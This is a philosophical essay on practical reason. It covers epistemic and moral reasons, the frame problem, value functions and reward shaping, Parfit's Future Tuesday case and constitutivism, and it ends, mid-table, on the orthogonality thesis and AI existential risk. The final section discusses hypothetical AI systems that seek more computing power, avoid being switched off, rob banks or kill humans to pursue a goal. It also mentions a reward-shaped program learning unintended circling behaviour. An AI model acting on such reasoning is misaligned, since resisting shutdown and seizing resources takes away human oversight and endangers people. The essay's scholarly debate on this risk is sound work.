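Norton thinks it is a mistake to call these criteria values. People pursue values for their own sake, he says, whereas scientists want simplicity only because it helps them find the truth. He also says people can choose their values freely but can't choose which criteria lead to the truth, any more than they can make sheep entrails predict the weather. His first point seems correct about most scientists. An inconsistent theory must be false somewhere, which is a good reason to avoid inconsistency even if nobody values consistency for itself. Norton thinks simplicity is a stand-in for background facts about a particular subject, and is a good guide only where those facts hold. His second point assumes that nobody can be wrong about values, which realists deny.

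Putnam, who insists that epistemic values are values too, agrees that their purpose is to help people describe the world correctly. But he points out, following Roderick Firth, that nobody can check whether they achieve this without relying on those same values. To find out whether coherent and simple theories have usually turned out to be true, a historian has to decide which past theories were true and which records to trust, and she will use coherence and simplicity to decide. Putnam thinks this circular justification is good enough. But if people may rely on basic standards of reasoning that they can't justify independently, one can ask whether they may also rely on basic moral standards.

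### From reasons for belief to moral reasons

Cuneo (2007), in *The normative web*, develops this thought into an argument for moral realism. Part of it answers people who reject objective moral reasons because they seem too strange to exist, as Mackie did:

1. The features that make objective moral reasons seem suspect also belong to objective reasons for belief.
2. There are objective reasons for belief.
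3. So those features do not show that there are no objective moral reasons.

The most important of these features is that both kinds of reason apply to people whatever they want. A man who wants to believe that smoking is harmless still has reason to believe that it isn't, just as a man who enjoys tormenting cats still has reason to stop. James Lenman's review of *The Normative Web* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists others. Both kinds of reason depend on ordinary facts in a way that is hard to explain, are hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world, and don't seem to cause anything. People also disagree deeply about both. Disputes about religion, for example, are partly about what counts as good evidence.

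Cuneo supports the second premise by arguing that denying it is self-defeating. Someone who holds that there are no reasons for belief can't consistently claim that we have reason to believe this.

Cuneo's own conclusion is stronger. His first premise is that if there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts, meaning facts about what is justified, irrational and so on. Since there are epistemic facts, he infers that there are moral facts, and from this he argues for moral realism. Rutten (2010), in *On Cuneo's Defence of the Parity Premise*, finds Cuneo's defence of the first premise inadequate. The shared features don't by themselves establish this premise. If somebody argues that there can't be mermaids because no mammal could live in the sea, the existence of whales refutes the argument but doesn't show that there are mermaids. Reasons for belief could likewise refute Mackie's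 argument without showing that there are moral reasons. Street's evolutionary argument, for instance, would still need an answer.

Critics also attack the parity itself. In *Moral and epistemic open-question arguments*, Heathwood (2009) argues that epistemic facts may be descriptive facts, while moral facts can't be. He uses Moore's open-question test. Someone who knows that an act would cause the most pleasure can still sensibly ask whether it is right. But if she knows that the evidence makes it overwhelmingly probable that astrology is false, it is much less clear what she would be asking by wondering whether it is reasonable to believe that it is false. Lenman similarly suggests that when we call smoke a reason to believe there is a fire, we often mean only that smoke makes fire more probable, which is a fact about smoke and fire that Mackie would accept. Christopher Cowie has also argued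 that evidence differs from moral reasons in this way.

*Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity* denies that realists must choose between Cuneo's argument and Moore's. Lotteries give one reason to think the epistemic question is sometimes open. A woman with one ticket out of a million knows it will almost certainly lose, but philosophers disagree about whether she may believe that it will lose or only that it very probably will. They agree about the probability, so they seem to disagree about something else. Heathwood and Cowie still have a good reply to Cuneo. They can say that facts about evidence are ordinary facts, and that any further demand to believe what the evidence supports is as suspect as a moral demand.

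Another reply is that epistemic norms are only instrumental. Hilary Kornblith points out that nearly everyone has an interest in true beliefs, because we need to know how to get what we want, whatever that is. Lenman compares facts about evidence with a book of facts about catching fish. Highly intelligent cows might admire the book's accuracy but have no use for it, while equally intelligent seals would treat it as a guide to life. On this view, we follow facts about evidence because we care about being right, and nothing requires a creature with different concerns to do the same.

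Thomas Kelly raised the best-known objection to this view in 2003. A woman who plans to see a film may want very much not to know how it ends. If a stranger on the bus reveals the ending, she has excellent reason to believe it, though believing it serves none of her goals and spoils one of them. Cuneo argues similarly. In Lenman's version of Cuneo's example, a man whose goal is always to think the worst of someone sees her rescue children from a fire. He is justified in believing that she is brave, whatever his goal. An instrumentalist can say that a general habit of following the evidence serves people well, since they can't tell in advance which truths they will need. That explains why the habit is good, but not why the woman on the bus has a reason to believe what she heard about the ending. The instrumentalist may do better to join Heathwood and say that the woman has strong evidence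 about the ending, and that there is no further fact about what she ought to believe.

Some philosophers accept the parity and give up both kinds of reason. Jonas Olson, in a 2014 defence of moral error theory, accepts that there are no irreducible reasons for belief. He denies that this is self-defeating, because an argument can have true premises and a true conclusion even if nobody has an objective reason to believe the conclusion. He can also say that a belief is correct by the standards of science, as a move can be correct by the rules of chess. Bart Streumer, in a 2017 book, defends an error theory about all normative judgements, including those about reasons for belief. He argues that nobody can fully believe this theory, because they would have to accept that there is no reason to believe it. He adds that our inability to believe the theory doesn't make it false. Both positions are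 consistent, but most people are more confident that they have reason to believe the earth is round than they are of any premise in Mackie's argument, so it seems sensible for them to give up the premise first.

Even if moral and epistemic reasons both exist, someone could respond well to evidence and ignore moral reasons, as the poisoner does. Cuneo's argument could show that the poisoner is wrong about what he ought to do. Showing that he also reasons badly would require a further argument that a good reasoner must respond to moral reasons as well as to evidence.

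## How an agent decides what is worth thinking about

A poisoner has to pick out the dose as something to think about before he can ask whether he is sure enough about it. He finds out whether his victim takes sugar in his tea and ignores the bricks in the chimney, but it is hard to explain how he knows the bricks don't matter if he hasn't thought about them.

### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into a version of this difficulty in 1969, while trying to make computers reason about actions in formal logic. It is easy to write a rule that moving a box changes where the box is, but the computer also needs rules that moving it doesn't change its colour, or who is prime minister, and so on for every action and every fact. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. Philosophers applied the name to the broader problem of how an agent with limited time can tell which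 consequences of an action are relevant without going through all of them.

Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, and the bomb comes too, because it is also on the wagon. The robot knew where the bomb was but hadn't worked out that moving the wagon would move the bomb. Its designers therefore build a second robot that works out the consequences of whatever it plans to do. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot is instructed to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room, identifying thousands of them and ignoring each one, until the bomb explodes.

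The third robot sorts the consequences only after deriving them, which is too late to save any time. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, illustrates how fast the possibilities multiply. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, so there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Faster computers help very little, since a machine 900 times as fast could look only two moves further ahead.

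### Values as relevance filters

Heylighen, who draws on the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, thinks that values solve the frame problem. He defines values broadly, as systematic preferences for some options over others. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No agent in a realistic environment can examine every possibility.
2. So it has to select what is relevant before working out the consequences.
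3. Values make this selection.
4. So an intelligence cut off from values would be paralysed.

Animals illustrate the third step. Their eyes pick out food and predators and largely ignore the background, and a bitter taste makes them spit out a berry before it can poison them. Evolution has accumulated many such mechanisms, each handling part of a situation without calculating its overall value. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to intelligence in the real world. He argues that a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to foresee everything that might get in its way. It might replace its wooden parts with metal to avoid termites, replace the metal with concrete to avoid rust, and then have to deal with concrete rot.

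Ronald de Sousa had made a similar claim about emotions in 1987. Logic and evidence don't determine which facts a person should attend to, which inferences are worth drawing or which options to take seriously. De Sousa proposed that emotions fill this gap by making some things stand out. A jealous man who notices two wine glasses in the sink begins to suspect his partner of an affair, though someone else could see the same glasses and infer nothing. He may be wrong, and jealousy will then lead him to notice other things that seem to support his suspicion.

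The first two steps of Heylighen's argument are convincing. The third is true if "values" means anything that ranks some possibilities above others, but in that sense a single final end might supply all the values an agent needs. The paperclip machine doesn't have to foresee every obstacle. The manager of an ordinary paperclip factory deals with the likeliest ones and puts up with the rest, and no agent could do much better. Heylighen's view of language models also suggests that a filter need not involve caring about anything. He thinks these models have no drives or ends of their own, yet they go straight to plausible answers because they have learned from human writing what tends to be relevant. (He thinks they absorb moral values in the same way, which is a further claim.)

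### Planning with goals

Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*, reaches a similar starting point by considering how an agent could plan. One method is to list every possible state of the world, give each a value, and search for the best path through them. Even if only 300 yes-or-no facts mattered, there would be 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰, which Pollock notes is about a trillion times the estimated number of elementary particles.

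An agent can narrow down which plans to consider by adopting goals. It picks something that would probably improve matters, such as having a bowl of vanilla ice cream, and looks only for plans that would bring it about. A plan that achieves a goal is probably worth something, unlike most plans made up at random. The agent still has to check each plan for side effects. For example, if a friend will provide the ice cream only if the agent eats a dill pickle first, accepting the offer achieves the goal, but the pickle spoils the ice cream.

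The agent also has to store its values compactly. Suppose 150 features of a situation matter to someone. They can occur in 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, about 10⁴⁵, and nobody could remember a ranking of that many. Pollock proposes storing a number for each feature and adding the numbers when needed, with a few extra entries for features that interact, such as ice cream and pickles. The agent should treat the sums as defaults and correct them when it learns they are wrong.

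Pollock thinks that the numbers ultimately come from people's general feeling of liking or disliking their present situation. A woman may say for years that she likes foreign travel before she realises that she has been miserable on every trip, and she should then lower the value she gives it. People can't be born with a number for democracy, because they aren't born knowing what democracy is. They have to acquire such values through experience, starting from simple responses such as hunger and pain. Even the feeling can mislead, since a man may be happy only because he falsely believes he has finished a great work of physics.

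On this account, evaluation is part of cognition and responds to evidence, which fits the third and fourth tests for a cognitive faculty. But the traveller learns from the evidence only what she will like. Pollock sees no plausible way for an agent to derive its basic values from facts about the world, and thinks the designer of a simple artificial agent could just build some in. The same planning machinery would work if those values were set to different numbers.

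### The value of a computation

In work published around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made precise the idea that some things are more worth thinking about than others. They treated thinking as an action with costs and benefits:

value of a computation = expected result of choosing after it − expected result of choosing without it − its cost

For example, a woman who sells roast chestnuts can spend the evening on her usual corner and make £10. Or she can go to the fairground, where she will make £16 if the fair is on and nothing if it isn't. The fair comes every other week, and she has forgotten which week this is, so there is an even chance that it is on. She could work out whether it is on from her old receipts.

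If she doesn't go through the receipts, she should go to the corner, because the fairground would bring in only £8 on average. If she does, then half the time she will find that the fair is on and make £16 there, and half the time she will find that it isn't and make £10 at the corner. Her expected earnings rise from £10 to £13, so going through the receipts is worthwhile if she values the time and trouble at less than £3. Whether it is worthwhile also depends on how much she could earn at the fair.

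| Takings if the fair is on | Expected result without checking | Expected result after checking | Most that checking is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9 | £10, at the corner | £10 | £0 |
| £16 | £10, at the corner | £13 | £3 |
| £30 | £15, at the fairground | £20 | £5 |

In the first row, checking is worth nothing because she would go to the corner whatever she found out. The poisoner can likewise ignore the bricks, because no number of them would change what he does. Epistemic norms would tell him how to weigh evidence about the number, but he has no use for that evidence.

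One difficulty is that working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. If the chestnut seller spent an hour deciding whether to look through her receipts, she would have done better just to look. Russell and Wefald's programs therefore used quick estimates, considering one step of thinking at a time as if they had to act immediately afterwards. This works fairly well in board games, where a program has to decide which moves to analyse further, but it can miss cases in which two steps are useful only together. The method also needs some advance idea of which lines of thought are likely to be useful. Otherwise an agent would have to consider the bricks to recognise that they are irrelevant, like Dennett's third robot.

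### Value functions and emotions

An agent can learn such estimates from experience. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores how well it has done. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the value of a position would then be the program's estimated chance of winning from it.

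The usual method of learning a value function extends the equation that described how a teacher might learn about sarcasm:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.6, then makes a move, loses its queen and lowers the estimate to 0.1. The game isn't over, so there has been no reward yet. But with a learning rate of 0.2, the estimate for the earlier position falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the program begins to avoid such positions. The estimates also limit how far it has to search. If there are about 30 possible moves each turn, it can look four moves ahead and compare the positions it reaches, which takes about 810,000 sequences instead of the 30⁶⁰ needed to search 60 moves to the end of the game.

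In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, Patel asked Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, what in machine learning corresponds to emotion. Sutskever answered that it should be "some kind of a value function thing". He recalled reading about a man with brain damage who felt no emotion. The man was still articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution has somehow built emotions into the human value function, and that people need this to be effective. He also thought that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because she can sense at once how badly she is driving.

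The comparison resembles Damasio's explanation of why EVR dithered, and the evidence for it has the same weaknesses. Sutskever presented the idea tentatively. He said machine learning had no great analogy to emotion, because value functions didn't play a prominent role in it at the time, and that anything you can do with a value function you can do without one, "just more slowly". But an agent with limited time may not find a good move at all if it searches a million times more slowly.

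It also matters whether an emotion resembles a value function, which prediction errors can correct, or a reward, which they can't. A learner driver's unease at drifting towards the kerb is like a value function, because it predicts a crash. The pain of the crash is more like a reward. If emotions only serve as predictions, an agent could use something like them whatever its final end.

### Estimates learned from winning and losing

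AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows that a single goal can produce a very good relevance filter. Its designers gave it the rules of chess but no advice about strategy. Its neural network takes a position and estimates the result of the game. It also gives each possible move a probability, which the program uses to choose which moves to examine. At first both outputs are useless, but the program improves them by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the actual result and its probabilities come closer to the moves that the program's search favoured.

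After playing tens of millions of games, AlphaZero was better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs. It won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million, so its advantage came from choosing better positions to examine. Nobody programmed it to treat an exposed king as dangerous, but it learned to do so, in effect, because players with exposed kings tend to lose.

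The main reply to Heylighen is that AlphaZero needs evaluations at every step but derived them all from winning and losing. If its designers had used the rules of the chess variant in which players try to get rid of all their pieces, the same procedure would presumably have taught the program to rate losing its queen as good. Heylighen is right that knowledge and evaluation are mixed in such a system, because one network contains both. But the designers could still change the system's goal by changing the rule about who wins.

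Chess suits this method unusually well because every game has a clear result and the program can play millions of them. The poisoner can't practise that way, so he has to rely on what he already knows about kitchens, coroners and tea, most of which he or somebody else learned while pursuing other ends. An agent with only one end and no such knowledge might take far too long to learn what matters to it. So even if the evaluations could in principle come from any end, some ends may be much easier to learn from than others.

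### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has developed this worry into a broader criticism of the orthogonality thesis. Taylor's obliqueness thesis, from 2024, is that agents with limited computing power don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and final ends, which stay the same. As these agents become more intelligent, their values tend to change, but they don't all converge. The thesis is called "oblique" because Taylor places real values between orthogonal ones, which would be independent of intelligence, and diagonal ones, which would converge as intelligence increased.

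One of Taylor's arguments is that a change in an agent's beliefs can be offset by a change in its values. A man who takes an umbrella to work may think there is a 20% chance of rain and count getting wet as a loss of 10, or he may think the chance is 40% and count it as a loss of 5. In both cases the expected loss from going without the umbrella is 2, and he takes it. Taylor shows that, in general, if an agent doubles the weight it gives to some possibilities and halves the worth of everything that happens in them, all its choices stay the same. Since beliefs surely depend on intelligence, Taylor infers that values probably do too. But the argument shows only that an observer can't separate the man's beliefs from his values by watching what he chooses, not that they aren't separate in him. Taylor doesn't consider it the strongest of the arguments.

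Another argument is that intelligence influences what agents prefer by making their preferences more consistent. Someone with circular preferences among apples, pears and plums might pay a penny for each exchange and end up with the fruit he started with. More intelligent agents tend to notice such losses and remove the inconsistency. This seems right, but it rules out very few ends, since wanting nothing except paperclips is also consistent.

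People describe what they value in terms of what they believe about the world, so learning more can force them to change their ends. A medieval doctor's final end might be to keep people's four humours in balance. When he learns that there are no humours, he has to change that end. He might decide to care about health or the chemistry of the blood, or he might give up medicine, but the facts don't determine which replacement is right. Taylor thinks that more intelligent agents will keep having to revise their ends like this as their picture of the world improves, and knows of no satisfactory general method for translating the old ends into the new terms.

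Taylor models such changes with logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. Some statements can never be proved or refuted from a given set of axioms. Further computation still changes their probabilities and makes them more consistent with each other, but the probabilities need not approach any particular number. If values behave like this, an agent can't divide its outlook into a part that reflection doesn't change and a part that it settles. Taylor guesses that values are only about three degrees from the diagonal, but admits it is unclear what that number would measure.

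Taylor later gave a simpler example from the computer game Minecraft. Rewarding a program only for finishing the game fails in practice, because a beginner acting at random never gets near the end. A program rewarded for exploring and collecting resources is much more likely to finish, even though its designers don't reward finishing. Taylor concludes that reinforcement learning is not orthogonal, since some ends make a learner more capable than others do.

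Other experience with such games supports the factual part of this. EleutherAI, a research group that built a testing ground on an open-source game similar to Minecraft, found that a simple learning program couldn't learn to break wood without assistance. It flailed and hardly ever broke a block that earned a reward. In 2023 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their program Dreamer had learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without watching people play, but they rewarded it for each of twelve steps on the way, such as getting its first log and making an iron pickaxe.

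### Rewards for getting closer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the main defenders of the orthogonality thesis, replies to arguments of this kind that a paperclip maximiser doesn't need to enjoy science to do science. It only has to understand that research tends to produce knowledge it can use to make paperclips. Likewise, a program that understood Minecraft could explore because exploring helps it to finish the game. This is plausible for an agent that already understands a good deal, but the beginner in Taylor's example doesn't yet understand anything.

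Designers can help an agent that is just starting to learn by adding rewards for progress, a method called reward shaping, but these rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded whenever it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it headed away.

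Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. The designer gives every situation a number, its potential, which might be higher the closer the cyclist is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from one situation to the next is then:

extra reward = γ × potential of the next situation − potential of the present one

Here γ is the discount, a number slightly below 1 by which the program multiplies future rewards for each step it has to wait. Without the discount, a cyclist who rides from 100 metres away to 90 gains 10 and loses 10 by riding back, so circling earns nothing. In general, each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts. Over a long enough run, the discounted extra rewards cancel except for the potential of the starting point. Every way of behaving therefore receives the same total extra reward, and whichever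 was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues proved this, and traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that don't have this form.

The theorem helps defenders of orthogonality. A designer could assign a higher potential to states in which a Minecraft program owns an iron pickaxe, and the best policy would still be the one that finishes the game soonest. The same technique would work if the final goal were to cover the map with pumpkins. So an agent can usefully evaluate intermediate steps without acquiring a new final goal.

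But the theorem is only about which policy is best, and a program may take a very long time to find it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that, for the standard learning methods, such extra rewards have the same effect as starting the program with different estimates. If those estimates are too low, the time it takes to find the goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions, but it grows far more slowly if they are optimistic and actions have predictable results.

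Imagine a row of 30 rooms, each with two doors, one leading to the next room and the other back to the start. An agent that chose doors at random would need about two billion moves, on average, to get through. An agent that assumes any untried door is a good one, and remembers which doors sent it back, needs at most 495. Both agents could have the same final goal, and the best route is the same for both. They differ because the second agent treats the unknown as promising, which is a simple kind of curiosity.

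Many rewards for curiosity also fall outside the theorem. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares programs that seek novel experiences, programs that seek to reduce their uncertainty and programs that seek control over what happens next, in small artificial worlds where ordinary rewards are rare. The three explore differently. A reward for novelty depends on what the program has seen before as well as on where it is, so it doesn't have the form that Ng and colleagues described. A program with such a reward might keep exploring when it could have finished its task. Exploring would then be a new goal, but the program might still do better than one that was rewarded only for finishing and never learned how to finish.

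Taylor's example is therefore good evidence against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, at least for simple learners, because some ends are harder to build into a capable agent than others. It is not evidence against the weak form, and Taylor accepts that some design might combine intelligence with any end. The example also does not favour good ends over bad ones, because the beginner needs an interest in exploring, which is as useful for spreading pumpkins as for anything else.

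People may have acquired their curiosity in a similar way. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but it gave them hunger, affection and curiosity about their surroundings rather than a desire for descendants above everything else. A mathematician who spends forty years on prime numbers may want to understand them for their own sake, even if curiosity evolved only because it was useful. The poisoner may have some of this curiosity too, and it may have helped him learn chemistry. But while planning the murder, he could notice every detail of how his victim makes tea and think about the man's summer plans only to check that he will be at home.

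## Whether reason can criticise final ends

Hume held that reasoning can correct someone's beliefs but not his final ends. In Book 2 of the *Treatise*, he allows that people call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, or when someone chooses means that won't get him what he wants. A friend who discovered a poisoner's plan might point out that the victim changed his will last month, or that the dose is too small. Even then, Hume thinks, the mistake is strictly in the belief. If the poisoner has his facts right and wants the man dead for its own sake, then on his view no reasoning could show that the poisoner is wrong to want it. Hume's own example is that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

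His argument is short:

1. Reasoning discovers only truth and falsehood.
2. A desire represents nothing, so it is neither true nor false.
3. So reasoning cannot discover that a desire is mistaken.

Hume can still condemn the poisoner, since he thinks condemnation comes from sentiment, but he can't accuse him of reasoning badly.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, rejects the first premise. He holds that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing, and that people reason about both. Someone who helps a stranger usually does so because the stranger needs help, and someone who reads a book may do so because it is witty. In each case the reason is a feature of the thing wanted, not the wanting itself. A desire is therefore open to criticism if nothing about its object is worth wanting. Parfit thinks such desires are rare. In his view it isn't irrational to like cold showers or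 to hate the squeak of chalk, and he calls Thomas Nagel's example, a wish that there should be parsley on the moon, an excellent whim.

### Future Tuesday Indifference

Parfit tests Hume's view on an imaginary man who cares about all of his future except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but beforehand he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the agony will be worse, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. Nor does he think that suffering will toughen him or serve as a penance, which might give him a reason to choose the worse pain. Parfit concludes that he is irrational, because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

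Since this man is so bizarre, Parfit compares him with people whose attitudes are closer to common ones. One cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks in eleven months, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Another gives generously to flood victims who live less than a mile from his home, and nothing to those a quarter of a mile further away. Many people care more about the near future and about their neighbours, but these two men draw a sharp line where nothing important changes. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit says that indifference to future Tuesdays is like the ordinary bias towards the near future, but more obviously arbitrary.

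A follower of Hume might agree that the man is irrational and try to explain why without judging his ends. One such explanation, which *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010) associates with Michael Smith, is that the man draws an arbitrary distinction within his own preferences. The paper also quotes Parfit's answer that a preference between two things is arbitrary only if no facts about them give us a reason for it. Everyone's preferences draw distinctions, so a critic who says that the day of the week is the wrong basis for one has to judge what is worth caring about, which Hume thought reasoning could not do.

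Another complaint is that the man's later choices undo his earlier ones. On Monday he might pay £50 to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, although it will hurt more. On Tuesday morning, when he minds the pain, he might pay another £50 to move it back. He is then £100 poorer and has the appointment he started with. This criticism doesn't depend on what is worth wanting, but it applies only because he starts to care about the pain again when Tuesday begins.

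Street defended a version of the man who stays indifferent to his pain when Tuesday comes. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, she distinguishes two cases. In Parfit's case, the man arranges agony for Tuesday and then tries to escape it when the day comes, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. In the other, a man called Indy is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. Perhaps through some odd evolutionary history, he goes through a weekly cycle, and on Tuesdays he is as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk on hot coals. He expects and undergoes the pain calmly, and never regrets it. Street thinks that once we imagine Indy in this much detail, he no longer seems obviously irrational, but coherent and merely concerned with different things from us.

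*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. He may simply prefer to have pain when it won't bother him, which is sensible. A fairer test offers him a choice between two machine-generated experiences. One is intense suffering on a Tuesday, during which he will believe it is Wednesday and mind the pain as he usually does. The other is moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

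This shows that Indy is an easier case than the one Parfit needs, but it doesn't identify the mistake in the harder case. If a man chooses the intense suffering and is consistent about everything else, Parfit can only say that suffering is worth avoiding on any day and that the man fails to see this. Most people would agree, but Street can explain their agreement by natural selection, since an animal that ignored future injuries one day in seven would probably not live long. We would expect the man to strike us as mad whether Parfit or Street is right.

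Street accepts the same conclusion about Allan Gibbard's imagined Caligula, who is fully informed and perfectly coherent, and wants above all to make other people suffer. In her view, he makes no mistake and has no reason to stop, though everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him.

### Norms that come with being an agent

Some philosophers, many of them inspired by Kant, hope to show that Caligula is mistaken without relying, as Parfit does, on independent truths about what is worth wanting. They think that certain norms apply to anyone who acts at all, a view called constitutivism. They usually compare acting to playing chess. Someone playing chess can't sensibly ask why checkmate should count as success, because trying to achieve it is part of playing. If acting has an aim of this kind, every agent is subject to a standard, whatever else it wants.

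Christine Korsgaard argued against Hume in 1997 that even the rule that people should take the means to their ends needs something besides desires. Suppose a man with an abscess says he wants to be rid of the pain but won't go to the dentist. If his end is whatever he wants most, then his end is evidently to avoid the drill, and he is achieving it. We can accuse him of failing to take the means to his end only if we say he is committed to getting rid of the pain even while he wants something else more. A strict follower of Hume could accept this argument and give up the rule, but most people who say that reason only finds means want to keep it.

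Korsgaard's main argument, from *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can notice an impulse and ask whether to act on it. She then needs a reason, and the strength of the impulse isn't one.
2. To treat something as a reason is to follow a principle. The principles she follows express her idea of who she is, for instance a doctor, a mother or a friend. Korsgaard calls these practical identities.
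3. She could give up any one of these identities, but she needs some of them, because otherwise she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She has this need because she is a human being who reflects, not because she is a doctor or a friend. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she is committed to valuing her own humanity.
5. Reasons are public. If her humanity is a source of reasons for her, other people's humanity is too.
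6. So she is committed to valuing the humanity of everyone.

If this argument works, the poisoner contradicts himself. He treats the inheritance as worth having because it matters to him, so he has to accept that what matters to a human being counts, including his victim's life, which matters to the victim.

The fifth step is the hardest to accept. Korsgaard compares reasons to the meanings of words, which cannot be private to one person on a view she takes from Wittgenstein. She also points out that when someone in pain shouts at her tormentor to stop, he hears a reason and not just a noise. But the poisoner can agree that his victim has an excellent reason not to drink the tea while denying that this gives him a reason not to serve it. Similarly, two couples bidding for the same house may each fully understand why the other wants it without having any reason to bid less.

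G. A. Cohen, in his reply in the same book, imagines a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and would despise himself if he shrank from a killing. The second step seems to give the Mafioso obligations just as it does a doctor. Korsgaard answers that he really does have an obligation, but that if he reflected further he would discover a deeper one to stop being a Mafioso. He would discover it only if his reflection took him through the fifth step.

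David Velleman proposes a more modest aim. He thinks people differ from things that merely move because they want their actions to make sense to them. A woman who finds herself in the kitchen with no idea why she went there will usually stop until she remembers that she wanted the scissors. On his account, a reason for an action is a consideration that would make the action intelligible to the person doing it, given how she sees herself. He claims only that this aim favours morality, because people who live together find it easier to understand themselves if they can also understand each other. This seems plausible for most people, but a man who sees himself as ruthless might make better sense to himself by serving the poison than by pouring it down the sink.

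### The shmagent

David Enoch objected in 2006 that constitutivism would not trouble anyone willing not to count as an agent. Even if Korsgaard shows that nobody counts as acting without valuing humanity, the poisoner can reply that he is a "shmagent", who does something very much like acting but lacks this commitment. Poisoning the tea would then not count as an action, but it would still kill his victim. To criticise him, a constitutivist has to show that he has a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, and this reason can't come from the nature of agency. Similarly, a man who arranges chess pieces into pretty patterns won't care that he isn't playing chess unless he already has a reason to play it.

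Constitutivists usually reply that people can't opt out of agency the way they can opt out of chess. Luca Ferrero argued in 2009 that a person can consider whether to play chess without playing it, but can't consider whether to be an agent without already being one, since deliberating is something agents do. She could end her agency by killing herself, but choosing to do so would itself be an exercise of agency. The shmagent who demands a reason to be an agent is therefore already acting as one, though he claims not to be.

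Enoch answered in 2011 that being unable to stop doing something doesn't give anyone a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose captors made him play chess all day could still ask whether he had any reason to win.

Ferrero's reply seems strongest when the aim of agency is minimal. Someone who asks for reasons appears to accept that some considerations count in favour of things, and it is hard to see how he could reject every norm of reasoning and still be asking a question. But Caligula and the poisoner accept that much. An aim that ruled them out would have to include something like concern for other people, and it is easy to imagine somebody who deliberates, chooses and carries out plans without that aim.

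### Two senses of intelligence

The dispute about reflection on ends also affects the argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument in this way:

1. People may realistically build superintelligent AI, and it would be out of their control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
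3. So superintelligent AI is an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain. The second is about instrumental intelligence, because Bostrom supports it by saying that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. If they are right, the argument is invalid even if its premises are true.

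One possible repair is to use general intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon think the second premise then looks doubtful, since a generally intelligent machine should be able to reconsider its goals, as a man brought up to count grains of sand might reconsider his.

The other repair is to use instrumental intelligence in both. A chess program that only searches for good moves is not dangerous, however well it plays. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the board and realise that it could win more often if it had more computing power or if nobody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon say that this ability to take a wider view belongs to general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child may use the same ability to realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

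Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason so widely about how to achieve its goal would not also reason about whether the goal is worth pursuing. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays Go. People who worry about such machines expect it to work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think these people need an argument for that limit. They could say that no goal is better than any other, or that a machine might see what was right and not be moved by it, but each of these would be a substantial extra premise.

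Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the original argument. Müller and Cannon mention four things that its defenders might say about intelligent agents and their goals, and Häggström considers each in turn:

| Possible claim | Häggström's view |
|---|---|
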